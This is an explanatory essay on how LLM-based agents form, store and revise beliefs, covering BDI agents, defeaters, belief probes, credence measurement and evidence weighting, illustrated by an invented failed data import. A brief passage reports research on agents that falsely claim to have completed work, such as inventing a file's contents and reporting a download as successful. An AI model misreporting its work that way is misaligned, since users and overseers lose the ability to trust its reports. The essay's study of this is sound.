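# Belief revision, confidence and justification in LLM-based agents

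## Language-model agents and what rational belief would require of them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. An LLM-based agent is a system in which such a model repeatedly chooses actions, such as searching the web, running a command or editing a file, and reads their results. Programmers already use these agents to find and fix bugs in software. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader move from systems that answer questions to systems that finish tasks.

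To finish a task, an agent has to take in information, draw conclusions from it and act on them. Long before language models existed, philosophers and logicians developed standards for what counts as evidence, how beliefs should change when new evidence comes in, how confident to be, and what makes a conclusion justified. An engineer can build a working agent without consulting these standards. This does little harm while the agent's conclusions are right, but the agent may have no orderly way to drop a wrong one.

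### How an agent works

A model by itself takes in one text, produces another and stops. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, therefore do not count it as an agent. To be one, it needs software that supplies at least memory, to carry information from one call of the model to the next, and tools for acting on an environment. This software is the scaffold. Many engineers now call it the "harness", and some keep "scaffold" for the parts that exist before a run begins, though Gertler and colleagues point out that the two are hard to distinguish in practice.

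The scaffold runs a loop. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) lists the phases for one working system, and other agents follow much the same order:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt, which contains standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's task.
2. It builds the context, the text that the model can read at this step. At first the context holds only the prompt. Later it also holds the model's own earlier output and the results of earlier actions.
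3. It sends the context to the model, which returns more text.
4. It checks that text for a tool call, a passage in a fixed format that gives the name of a tool and the inputs for it. If there is one, the scaffold runs the tool. The model never touches the outside world directly, as *SkVM* (2026) makes clear.
5. It appends the tool's result, the observation, to the context.
6. If the context has grown too long, it compacts the older parts, for instance into a summary. Then it goes back to the second phase.

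In the agents that *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes, the task ends when the model replies without a tool call. A scaffold can also stop the run at a fixed limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) explains that a scaffold should do so because the loop can run forever without an effective limit. The trajectory is the full record of steps, tool calls and observations on one task.

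Many agents also have a planner and persistent memory. The planner breaks the task into steps, orders them and decides when the work is finished. It may be a separate call to a model, or just a to-do list that the model writes and rereads. Persistent memory is text or data that the agent stores outside the context and reads in later steps or sessions, often a notes file or progress log. Without it, a new session has no information from the previous one except what the user or the scaffold puts into the prompt.

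### A failed import

In an invented example of this loop, a company copies data from a supplier every night. One morning the import has failed, and the company asks an agent to find out why. The agent first tries the company's access key on the supplier's sign-in server, which is a separate machine from the supplier's data service. The server accepts the key, and the model writes that the credentials are valid. The agent then sends three requests to the data service, one after another, and each times out. The model writes that the service is down, and infers that tomorrow's import must be cancelled because it would fail again. The agent saves these last two conclusions to its notes file, and the session ends.

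The service is in fact running, but the company's account has exceeded the supplier's per-account request limit, so the supplier's server leaves the surplus requests unanswered. The model's reasoning did not include this explanation.

Later that day, in a new session, a colleague has the agent send the same request from the company's second account, and the data arrive at once. This observation is in that session's context, but the session ends without a change to the notes file. When a third session begins that evening, the scaffold loads the notes, and the model reads that the service is down and that the import must be cancelled. The agent cancels the import, although it could have run from the second account.

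| Letter | Claim | What the agent had to go on | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | The service is down | Three timeouts, all from one account | No |
| L | Our account is being limited | The same timeouts | Yes |
| V | Our credentials are valid | The sign-in server accepted the key | Yes |
| C | Tomorrow's import must be cancelled | D | No |

### A loop without a store of beliefs

During the first session, D was a sentence in the context, among instructions, error messages and the model's own guesses. Afterwards it survived as a line in a notes file. Neither place is reserved for beliefs. The loop requires the scaffold to append each new observation, but it doesn't require anything to compare that observation with the existing text. The same context can therefore contain "The service is down" and, a few lines away, a successful reply from the service. The model may or may not notice the conflict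 when it next reads the text.

Earlier agent designs had an explicit place for beliefs. The best-known family is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, whose three parts come from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people plan and act. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, justified these parts by the needs of an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport. Such a system needs information about the wind, but it receives readings only from some aircraft at some times and places, so no single reading describes the whole wind field. It therefore needs a component that represents the state of the world, which it updates each time it senses something. Rao and Georgeff called this component the system's beliefs, whether the programmer builds it as a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. Desires are the system's objectives, and intentions are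 its currently chosen course of action. The system stores its intentions because reconsidering everything at every step takes too long, but it must sometimes reconsider them, or its plans will no longer fit the situation.

A BDI agent runs in a loop too. In each cycle it reads new events, generates options, adopts some of them as intentions, acts, and then drops goals it has reached or that have become impossible. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the step that matters most here, a belief revision function that takes each new percept together with the existing beliefs and keeps them from contradicting one another. In a BDI version of the import agent, D would have been an entry in the belief store. The second account's successful request would have gone through the revision function, and given a rule that a service which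 answers is not down, the function would have removed D.

The older systems would also have had trouble with this case. The practical version that Rao and Georgeff describe stores only simple facts about the current state of the world, without "or" or "if". It could have stored D or L separately, but not the statement "D or L", which is what three timeouts warranted. Removing D would not have guaranteed that the import went ahead, either. The airport system's sequencing agent keeps to a landing order until it believes that all the aircraft have landed, or until it no longer believes that the next one can make its assigned time. Neither condition depends on the reason for choosing that order. An import agent with the same kind of commitment could lose D and still carry out the cancellation, because cancelling would still be possible.

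Rao and Georgeff also conceded that a system does not need separate data structures for beliefs, desires and intentions. They favoured separate structures because these help the system communicate with people or other programs, and because they expected such a system to be easier to build and check. Some early programs could be inspected in a different way. DENDRAL, begun in 1965, worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra by generating candidates and eliminating those that did not match the spectrum, using explicit rules that a chemist could follow step by step. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) contrast DENDRAL with LLM-based agents, whose route to a conclusion largely cannot be inspected.

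Agiollo and Omicini observe that many LLM-based agents represent the world as text, and that their designers do not speak of beliefs at all. They think such text is easy to map onto a store of beliefs after the fact, but they still regard the trend as a mistake. They adopt from Ricci and colleagues the name "eliminativism" for the view that engineers can do without notions such as belief. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly object, on safety grounds, that today's agent frameworks lack both explicit beliefs and an update mechanism that an outsider could audit. By "belief" they mean a commitment, grounded in evidence, that a system stores, updates and acts on. They do not claim that a model has beliefs as people do. D fits part of this description, since the agent stored it and acted on it, but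 no part of the system was responsible for updating it.

### Belief, knowledge and credence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers treat belief as an attitude towards a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. A belief can be false. Knowledge requires a true belief and something more, because a lucky guess is not knowledge. For a long time the usual proposal was that knowledge is justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that this is not enough. A variation on the failed import illustrates his point. Suppose the service had broken down by coincidence while the account was over its limit, so that D was true. Even someone who thought the timeouts were a good enough reason to believe D would hesitate to say that the agent knew it, because the limit would have caused those timeouts even if the service had been working.

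Rao and Georgeff chose the word "belief" over "knowledge" because a system's beliefs only have to provide information about the likely state of its environment, and the assumptions behind them, such as that a sensor is accurate, are sometimes wrong.

Belief comes in two forms, all-or-nothing belief and credence. On the all-or-nothing view, one can believe a claim, disbelieve it (believe its negation) or suspend judgement. Credence is a degree of belief, which one can express as a probability between 0 and 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, Sophia believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria more strongly than she believes that Vienna has more inhabitants than Budapest. Philosophers disagree about how the two forms relate and have proposed several incompatible accounts.

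The difference affects what an agent does. After the third timeout, the agent could have suspended judgement on both D and L, or divided its credence between them. Either attitude would have given it a reason to try the second account, which would have taken little effort, before recommending the more drastic step of cancelling the import.

In many formal theories of all-or-nothing belief, a person's state of belief includes both their current beliefs and how they would revise them on learning something new. A notes file, even an accurate one, lists only the current beliefs.

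### Defeaters

In deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. Most everyday reasoning does not work like this. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) describes someone who uses a bowl labelled "sugar", tastes the coffee and discovers that the bowl held salt. The label justified the person's belief only until the first sip. New information that removes or weakens the support for a belief is called a defeater. McGrath, in *Undercutting Defeat*, distinguishes defeat from forgetting, which is another way to lose a justification. In defeat, the earlier ground is still there but no longer justifies the belief. The three timeouts likewise remain in the agent's trajectory after the second account has received its data.

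The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, as the successful request from the second account is for D. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the belief and its ground. If the agent had read in the supplier's documentation that the server ignores requests over the limit, the timeouts would have become much weaker evidence of an outage, though the agent would have learned nothing about whether the service was up. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If the second account's data had come from a stored copy on the company's own network, the reply would not have been evidence about the supplier, and the case for D would have been as strong as it was before the request.

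Philosophers also disagree about whether a defeater is a fact or a mental state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* explains this with a widget that looks blue under a blue light. For some, the defeater is the light itself, which prevents the observer from knowing that the widget is blue, even if the observer has not noticed the light. For others, it is the observer's belief that the light is blue, which removes the justification for believing that the widget is. In the first sense, the agent had a defeater from the start, because the supplier's handling of surplus requests prevented it from knowing D. In the second sense, it had none until the afternoon, when the successful reply entered its context. It is less clear whether the agent still had one in the evening, because nobody had copied that reply into the notes.

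### Four questions about the import

An observation is evidence for a claim if it makes the claim more probable, and it favours that claim over a rival only if it is more likely if the claim is true than if the rival is. The agent treated the timeouts as conclusive evidence for D, although L would have produced exactly the same timeouts.

When evidence counts against a belief, a rational agent also has to work out how much else to revise. Here the agent should have given up D, and also C, which was supported only by D. The new observation gave it no reason to revise V. But the agent kept both D and C in its memory after the second account's request had succeeded.

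Confidence comes in degrees, and an agent can be too confident even in a claim that turns out to be true. One test is calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The agent saved D as a fact, without noting that it was one of two possibilities still open.

Justification concerns the reasons behind a conclusion and whether they still hold when the agent acts. The agent cancelled the import on the basis of C, which rested only on D. By then, the only grounds for D had been defeated. The agent's notes didn't link C to D or D to the timeouts, so it had nothing to check in the evening session. Truth maintenance records such links so that a conclusion is withdrawn when its reasons fail.

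## What counts as a belief of an agent

The import agent wrote that the service was down, saved the sentence and later acted on it, so it is convenient to say that the agent believed D. A simple script can also store a line of text and act on it, but few people would say that the script has beliefs. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what more a language model would need to have beliefs.

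### From knowledge to belief

The shortest argument that models have beliefs starts from the fact that they seem to know things. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, set it out before criticising it:

1. Language models know things about the world. Many of them reliably answer "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France.
2. To know something is to believe it.
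3. So language models have beliefs.

Almost all philosophers accept the second premise, but the first is weak. A person can learn about the world from a dictionary, or learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but the dictionary and the snow only carry information, without knowing anything. A model's reliable answers show that people can come to know things by using it, which is a weaker claim than that the model knows them.

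Hofweber and colleagues then grant that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of these states are beliefs. A belief is defective simply by being false, but not every representation is. Someone who only imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake if it is false. In pre-training, the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its probabilities for the next word match a large body of text. An internal state that helps with this is not defective even if it is false, and a simple but inaccurate picture of the world might predict the text better than a true one. On this view, a model that has only been pre-trained therefore has no beliefs, however rich its picture of the world.

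Most models that people use have also been fine-tuned, a process in which human raters may reward truthful answers, among other things. Hofweber and colleagues think this can give internal states the function of being true, and so make them beliefs. A link to a camera might do the same, and so might training on text selected for its truth. They concede that the connection between fine-tuning and truth is loose, because raters reward what they take to be true.

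The same distinction determines which models ought to be coherent. A person with contradictory beliefs violates a norm of rationality, but a toaster isn't irrational, because those norms don't apply to it. A pre-trained model that captures internet text well should contradict itself, because the text does. The norm does apply to a model fine-tuned for truthfulness, since contradictory beliefs cannot all be true.

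Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject the related argument that a system which only predicts words cannot believe anything. They think it wrongly infers how a system reaches its goal from what the goal is. Natural selection favours reproduction, not truth, yet people track the truth in at least some domains. The comparison is also a problem for Hofweber and colleagues. If the training objective sets the standard for the states it produces, then reproductive success would seem to be the standard for human beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues would need some other source for the truth standard in people, and it's not obvious that a pre-trained model could not share it.

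### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for when "belief" is a useful name for a representation inside a model. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Researchers search for such representations with probes, which are small separate programs that take the model's activations (the numbers inside the network while it processes a sentence) and estimate whether the model treats the sentence as true.

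*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, because those beliefs are supposed to explain its success. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to meet this requirement, with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that matches truth only in sentences without "not".

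*Coherence* requires the representation to respect logic and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. A representation that marks "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" as false would fail. Coherence alone is not enough, because other properties of sentences, such as being believed by most Westerners, are roughly as coherent as truth.

*Uniformity* requires that the same method of reading the representation work across subjects. If the method worked for statements about the sizes of numbers but not for statements about the locations of cities, the representation would not be uniform. Marks and Tegmark found a milder failure of uniformity, in which the pattern that separates true from false differed between affirmative and negative sentences about cities.

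*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Suppose a user is going out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers alter the activations so that the model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using the representation. If it still recommends the umbrella, the representation does not meet the requirement, at least for this task.

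None of this requires every belief to be true, so D could still qualify. Herrmann and Levinstein also considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate. They found this philosophically defensible, but reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

### Can anyone measure a model's credence?

Researchers often report that a model is, say, 75% confident of something. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) asks what such reports mean, whether models have credences, and whether current methods could measure them.

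They conclude that researchers mean their reports of a model's confidence literally. The reports can't be shorthand for next-word probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence about all sorts of facts, such as who directed a film. Nor are they just claims about useful numbers extracted from a model. Researchers worry that a model might merely imitate a well-calibrated person, which makes sense only if they want to measure the model's own confidence.

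Keeling and Street find the evidence inconclusive on whether LLMs have degrees of confidence. A model that can move around a simulated environment by text commands and then describe it might be relying on degrees of confidence about the layout, but statistical patterns in language might also explain its success. Probes show that activations contain information about truth, but they would show the same in a system whose desires happened to line up with the truth.

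Keeling and Street's most practical doubts are about measurement. One method is to ask the model to state a number, but the answer is drawn at random, so another run may give a different one. A second method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, but the counts depend on settings that the user chooses. One such setting is the temperature, the number by which the program divides the model's raw scores before converting them into probabilities. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model answers "yes" to "Is the service down?" three times as often as "no", which suggests a credence of 75%. Halving the temperature squares the ratio to nine to one, which raises the same model's apparent credence to 90%. At temperature 2 it is about 63%. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, but they know of no account of why the resulting frequencies should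 reflect a credence.

A third method reads the probability of an answer such as "True" directly from the model. Here the difficulty is that the model assigns probabilities to words, whereas credences apply to propositions. Hofweber and colleagues propose a bridge. Take the question "Is it the case that *p*?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting ("yes", "sure", "indeed"), do the same for dissent, and set

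credence in *p* = assent / (assent + dissent).

If the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to assent, 0.20 to dissent and 0.20 to evasive answers, its credence is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The proposal applies only to models that have not learned to lie. It also has a problem in cases like the import. A model that assigns 0.03 to assent, 0.01 to dissent and 0.96 to "I can't tell from three timeouts" also gets a credence of 0.75, even though suspending judgement was a good response to the evidence.

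### Beliefs as stored commitments

Engineers can use a less demanding definition of belief. Rao and Georgeff, like Li and colleagues, treat a belief as something a system stores, updates and acts on, so one finds out what an agent believes by reading what it has stored and watching what it does. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) applies a similar approach to conversation, examining whether a model endorses a claim, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it.

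Sokol and colleagues then tested how firmly models keep commitments that much else depends on, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 or that the Earth is not flat. Their scripted challenges appealed to the model's friendship with the user or argued that a model cannot really know anything, but offered no evidence against the claim. All sixteen models, eight from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, at some point endorsed a falsehood or suspended judgement, although some of the newer ones held out longer. The criterion was lenient, since a model counted as giving way at a given turn if it did so in one run out of five, and the researchers did not test people with the same script. Still, a commitment that exists only in a conversation can apparently be quite easy to dislodge. By contrast, once D was in the notes file, it outlasted the observation that contradicted it.

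### Predicting one answer from another

If beliefs guide action, knowing a system's beliefs should help an observer predict what it will do. Interpretationists define belief in terms of this predictive value. In Goldstein and Lederman's version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if an observer can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires.

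Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this into an experiment on nine models. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. They gave the model 16 separate prompts for each case, using three to ask how probable the claim was and thirteen to ask for a decision. Some of the decision prompts posed the same problem in different words. For example, an instruction to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least one third is equivalent to a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if not.

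Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each yes-or-no decision they assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*, with β above zero.

Each prompt has its own α and β, which they estimated on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from the probability answers alone and used it to predict the decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions alone and used it to predict the probability answers. The way answers depend on *z* has to be restricted, because otherwise one number could encode any behaviour.

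For the strongest models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much poorer for weak models, which also tended to respond differently to equivalent problems, for instance by requiring a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet. In the best models, one plainly stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers, which somewhat weakens Keeling and Street's worry about stated confidence. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

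An interpretationist can conclude that strong models have degrees of belief about these matters if the predictions are good enough, though the definition gives no threshold. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Someone who follows Hofweber and colleagues would still ask whether truth is the standard for the hidden state. The experiment also covered only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, so it is an open question whether the result carries over to an agent on a long task. Finally, an agent can be coherent in this way and still be wrong. An agent that gave D a probability of 95%, bet on D and cancelled the import would fit the model perfectly.

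*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study that Wilder also co-wrote, set a stricter test for stated probabilities. It asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate context, for a decision to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has, the decision should add no information about whether the patient is ill. If a model states 30% for each of a hundred patients, but the ones it diagnoses as ill are ill more often than the rest, its decisions draw on information that the 30% leaves out.

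All 16 combinations of four model configurations and four medical tasks failed this test. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama-4 Scout, but by only 5% or 6% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 at two settings. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine combinations and clearly did not in one. Passing both tests would only mean that the stated probabilities had not been shown to misrepresent the model's beliefs, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass them too. The models that did well on these tests also did not always state probabilities that were consistent with one another, as Bayesian coherence requires.

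The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Yamin and colleagues tested a single stated number, whereas Smolin and Wilder inferred theirs from many answers. Smolin and Wilder found that the decisions of highly capable models revealed little beyond the inferred number. A stated probability therefore seems to be a good but incomplete summary of what guides a highly capable model's decisions.

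### When belief and action come apart

An agent may choose badly because it misjudges its situation or because it does not act on a correct judgement. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to distinguish these failures in gpt-oss-20b. The model had to navigate a small grid, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned in text and chose one of four directions. The study covers 3,194 such decisions.

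Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door with probes, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each state. From these they calculated the expected regret of an action, which is how much value the agent should expect to lose compared with choosing the best action in whichever state is the real one. Regret has two parts:

regret = belief-action gap + value of perfect information.

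The belief-action gap is how much the agent loses by not taking the single action that is best given its uncertain beliefs. The remaining loss is what the agent would gain by learning the true state before acting.

The import example illustrates the sum, using invented values. The agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of D and L. Cancelling is worth 10 if D is true and 0 if L is, so its expected value is 5. Running the import from the second account is worth 4 if D is true and 10 if L is, so its expected value is 7. An agent that knew the true state would always get 10, so the expected regret of cancelling is 10 − 5 = 5. Of this, 7 − 5 = 2 is the belief-action gap, because running the import had the higher expected value given the agent's own credences. The remaining 10 − 7 = 3 is the value of finding out which explanation is right.

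In the grid, Okcu and colleagues compared the action that the model gave when they forced an immediate answer with the one it gave after reasoning:

| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

After reasoning, the model's actions fitted its estimated beliefs better, but those beliefs were less precise. Probes recovered the model's exact position in 34.8% of unfamiliar states before reasoning and 13.1% after. The improved fit therefore doesn't seem to come from a better grasp of the situation.

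These figures depend heavily on the inferred values, which predicted only 29.2% of unfamiliar actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it. Guessing evenly among four directions would get 25%. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the two gaps are not quite on the same scale. The fall from 0.467 to 0.268 is suggestive, but weaker evidence than the exact decomposition makes it look.

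In a further experiment that did not rely on the inferred values, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and forced it to choose. The choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning text (median 0.49). In a smaller sample, they also asked the model about its surroundings at these points. Only 14 of the 682 changes in preferred action came with a change in the correctness of any answer. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

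Okcu and colleagues also tried to steer the model by editing activations from which they could predict how decided it was. Pushing these towards a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random edit of the same size. A result like this would count against a representation under Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, although Okcu and colleagues caution that other edits might have worked. Editing the reasoning text was far more effective. When the model was still undecided, adding a single sentence that endorsed its second choice switched the action every time.

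### The weights, the running instance and the notes

So far "the model" has meant whatever holds the belief, but an agent has several candidates. One is the weights, the numbers fixed in training that every copy of the model shares. Another is an instance, which is the model together with the text in one context. A third is the agent's persistent memory.

Smolin and Wilder compared the first two. They had two models write five different pieces of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had in its context. The weights still mattered, since answers given after one piece of reasoning usually helped predict decisions made after another. But instances that saw the same three timeouts could end up with quite different credences in D, depending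 on what they had written along the way. It is disputed whether such instances really disagree or only appear to.

Memory files were not part of that experiment. Herrmann and Levinstein left open how consistent a model's beliefs should be over time, and expected the question to matter more once models had persistent memory. The import agent is an example of why it does. On the evening of the failed import, its weights contained at most a general expectation about what timeouts mean, and nothing about this supplier's service that day. The afternoon's instance had the successful reply in its context and, if asked, would probably have answered that the service was up, but the notes file still contained D.

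Like the dictionary, the file by itself contains information but does nothing with it. Once the scaffold loads the file and an instance acts on it, the two together have a stored commitment that guides action, which meets most of the engineering view's requirements. An interpretationist would reach a similar conclusion, because only attributing D to this combination predicts the cancellation. The same attribution would have poorly predicted what the afternoon's instance did. "The agent believes D" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which part of the system is meant and at what time.

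The choice of holder also determines where to make a correction. A researcher who questioned the model in a fresh context would have learned nothing about D, and training the weights further would not have removed the line from the file. Deleting D and C from the notes would have been enough to stop the evening session from cancelling the import.

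## What counts as evidence, and whether agents use it

The successful request from the second account was a strong reason to remove D from the notes, whereas the timeouts had been a weak reason to write it there. Probability theory measures the strength of such reasons with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if D is true) / P(observation if D is false).

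An observation with a ratio above 1 is evidence for D, and one with a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. If the ratio is exactly 1, the observation is no evidence either way. The ratio multiplies the odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the agent starts with odds of 1 to 4 for D, a probability of 20%, because most past failed imports had other causes. A request times out with a probability of 90% if the service is down and 60% if it is up, because some other causes of a failed import, including the request limit, also produce timeouts. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so one timeout raises the odds to 1.5 to 4, or 27%. Now suppose a successful reply has a probability of 90% if the service is up and 1% if it is down, since the data might come from a stored copy.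 The likelihood ratio for a successful reply is 0.01 / 0.9 = 1/90, which lowers the probability of D from 27% to about 0.4%.

The ratio also depends on which alternative D is compared with. If L also produces a timeout 90% of the time, the ratio for D against L is 1. The timeout makes both more probable and explanations such as a corrupted file less probable, but it doesn't change the odds between D and L.

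### Four kinds of text in one context

The scaffold puts everything the agent learns into the context as text. Some scaffolds label tool results, but the label identifies only the channel the text came through. How strongly the text supports a claim depends on how likely the same text would be to appear if the claim were false.

A direct measurement usually deserves the most weight as evidence, but only for what it measures. A timeout, for example, shows that one account got no answer within a certain time, but the service may still be running. Someone may also have tampered with the tool. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues point out in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* that evaluations usually test whether agents can use tools correctly, but not what happens when a tool's output is deceptive.

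A retrieved document was written before the agent searched for it, often for another purpose. If the supplier last updated its status page yesterday, the words "all systems working" are almost as likely to be there this morning if there is an outage as if there isn't, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The reliability of a report from a person or another agent depends on what the reporter could observe, and on how competent and honest the reporter is. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that claim to have completed operations they never performed. In its example, a download tool is unavailable, so the agent invents the file's contents, saves them and tells the user that the download succeeded. A report that a test succeeded is therefore weaker evidence than the test's output.

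The model's own earlier text should get the least weight as separate evidence. Once the timeouts are in the context, the sentence "The service is down" adds no further evidence, because the model would have written it even if L had been true. Earlier reasoning can still be useful, but its conclusion is supported only by its premises.

Models also seem to be poor at weighing one outside source against another. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked models questions with numerical answers, such as a country's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984. They then told the model that a named news site had given a figure, which was the true value multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, and asked again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in their reliability according to existing ratings. A model that weighs sources well should move its answer further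 for a reliable site than for an unreliable one that makes the same claim.

Over nearly 670,000 trials, the 13 models tested, the most recent being GPT-5, performed close to chance on this measure. Popularity affected their answers about twice as much as reliability did, though neither had much effect. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards claims that improved on their first answer, but no better at distinguishing sources. Simple instructions, such as one to rate the source's reliability before answering, helped somewhat. But the models saw only the name of a site, and a news site's general reputation is a modest guide to whether it has an obscure statistic right. Even an ideal reasoner might therefore not have distinguished the sites very sharply.

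### Does a tool turn a claim into an observation?

A scaffold that treats every tool output as an observation can end up treating a guess as a measurement. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, call this semantic laundering. They define a claim's warrant as the chain that links it to observations through accepted rules of inference. A step strengthens the warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new rule that has been independently shown to be correct, such as a mathematical derivation. Laundering occurs when a weakly warranted claim passes through a tool or another trusted interface and is then treated as strongly warranted without such a step.

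Romanchuk and Bondar argue that circular justification is inevitable in a system that meets three conditions:

1. The system treats the agent's claims and the outputs of tools as interchangeable.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the tool does.
3. Claims generated by a model can affect whether the system treats another claim as established.

Suppose the agent's model generates a claim, D, and sends it to an "outage expert" tool, which passes it to a second model. The second model returns the answer that D is correct. This answer counts as an observation under condition 2, and it can raise the status of D under condition 3. One generated claim has then helped to certify another without any new check of the service, and using a better second model would not change this.

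Romanchuk and Bondar divide tools into observers (such as sensors and database queries), computations (such as sorting) and generators (such as language models). They would count the results of observers and computations as observations, but not those of generators.

Search tools only partly fit this scheme. Some have a model summarise the pages, which makes them partly generators. When a tool returns a passage from the page itself, the agent has newly observed that the page contains those words, but the words may be strong or weak evidence for what they assert. An outage notice that the supplier posted ten minutes ago has a high likelihood ratio for D, while a forum post by another customer with timeouts has a low one. Condition 2 is therefore harmless when applied to the claim that a page contains a sentence, but a mistake when applied to what the sentence asserts. The same is true of a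 tool that reads the agent's notes file, because the agent correctly observes what the file says, but D is still only something that a model once wrote.

The outage expert fits the argument much better. If the second model receives only the statement that three requests timed out, its input is the same whether D or L is true. Its answer cannot depend on which is true, so given the timeouts, the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 for D against L.

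But the general conclusion is too strong. The second model may supply information that the agent's context lacked, for instance that many suppliers leave surplus requests unanswered. It may also reason better from the same facts, as a second doctor may read the same X-ray more accurately. If someone has measured how often the second model's judgements are right, an agent that has not worked out what the evidence implies can have good reason to believe its reply. Romanchuk and Bondar exclude this by definition, because they do not count the quality of reasoning as a ground for belief. Their proof also shows only that one model's claim can influence the status of another's. That is circular if the second model has no other basis for its claim, but otherwise it resembles ordinary testimony. They ran no experiments, and their view that the three conditions describe most current systems rests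 on a reading of a few common frameworks.

### Counting one timeout three times

Passing through several channels can also make one observation look like several. Suppose the agent reads about a single timeout in the connection log, again in a summary that the scaffold made of the log, and a third time in a message from another agent that had read the log. There was one timeout, so the probability of D should be 27%. If the agent treats each text as a separate observation, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 three times:

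1/4 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.84, which is a probability of 46%.

Seven copies would raise the probability that the service is down to 81%, although nothing more had happened to the service. The mistake is to apply the ratio of 1.5 to a text that isn't independent evidence. Once the agent has read the log, the summary is equally likely to mention the timeout whether or not the service is down, so its likelihood ratio is 1. At most, the summary confirms that the agent read the log correctly. To avoid the error, the agent needs some record of provenance that shows the three texts have one origin.

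The import agent's three timeouts were not independent, because a limit that blocks one request will also block another a moment later. After the first timeout, the other two mainly ruled out a momentary network fault, so the likelihood ratio for all three together was much lower than 1.5³. One request from the second account was more informative than any number of further requests from the first. Agreement among agents that share a model may likewise be weaker evidence than it seems, because they may share its errors.

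### Evidence that agents gather and do not use

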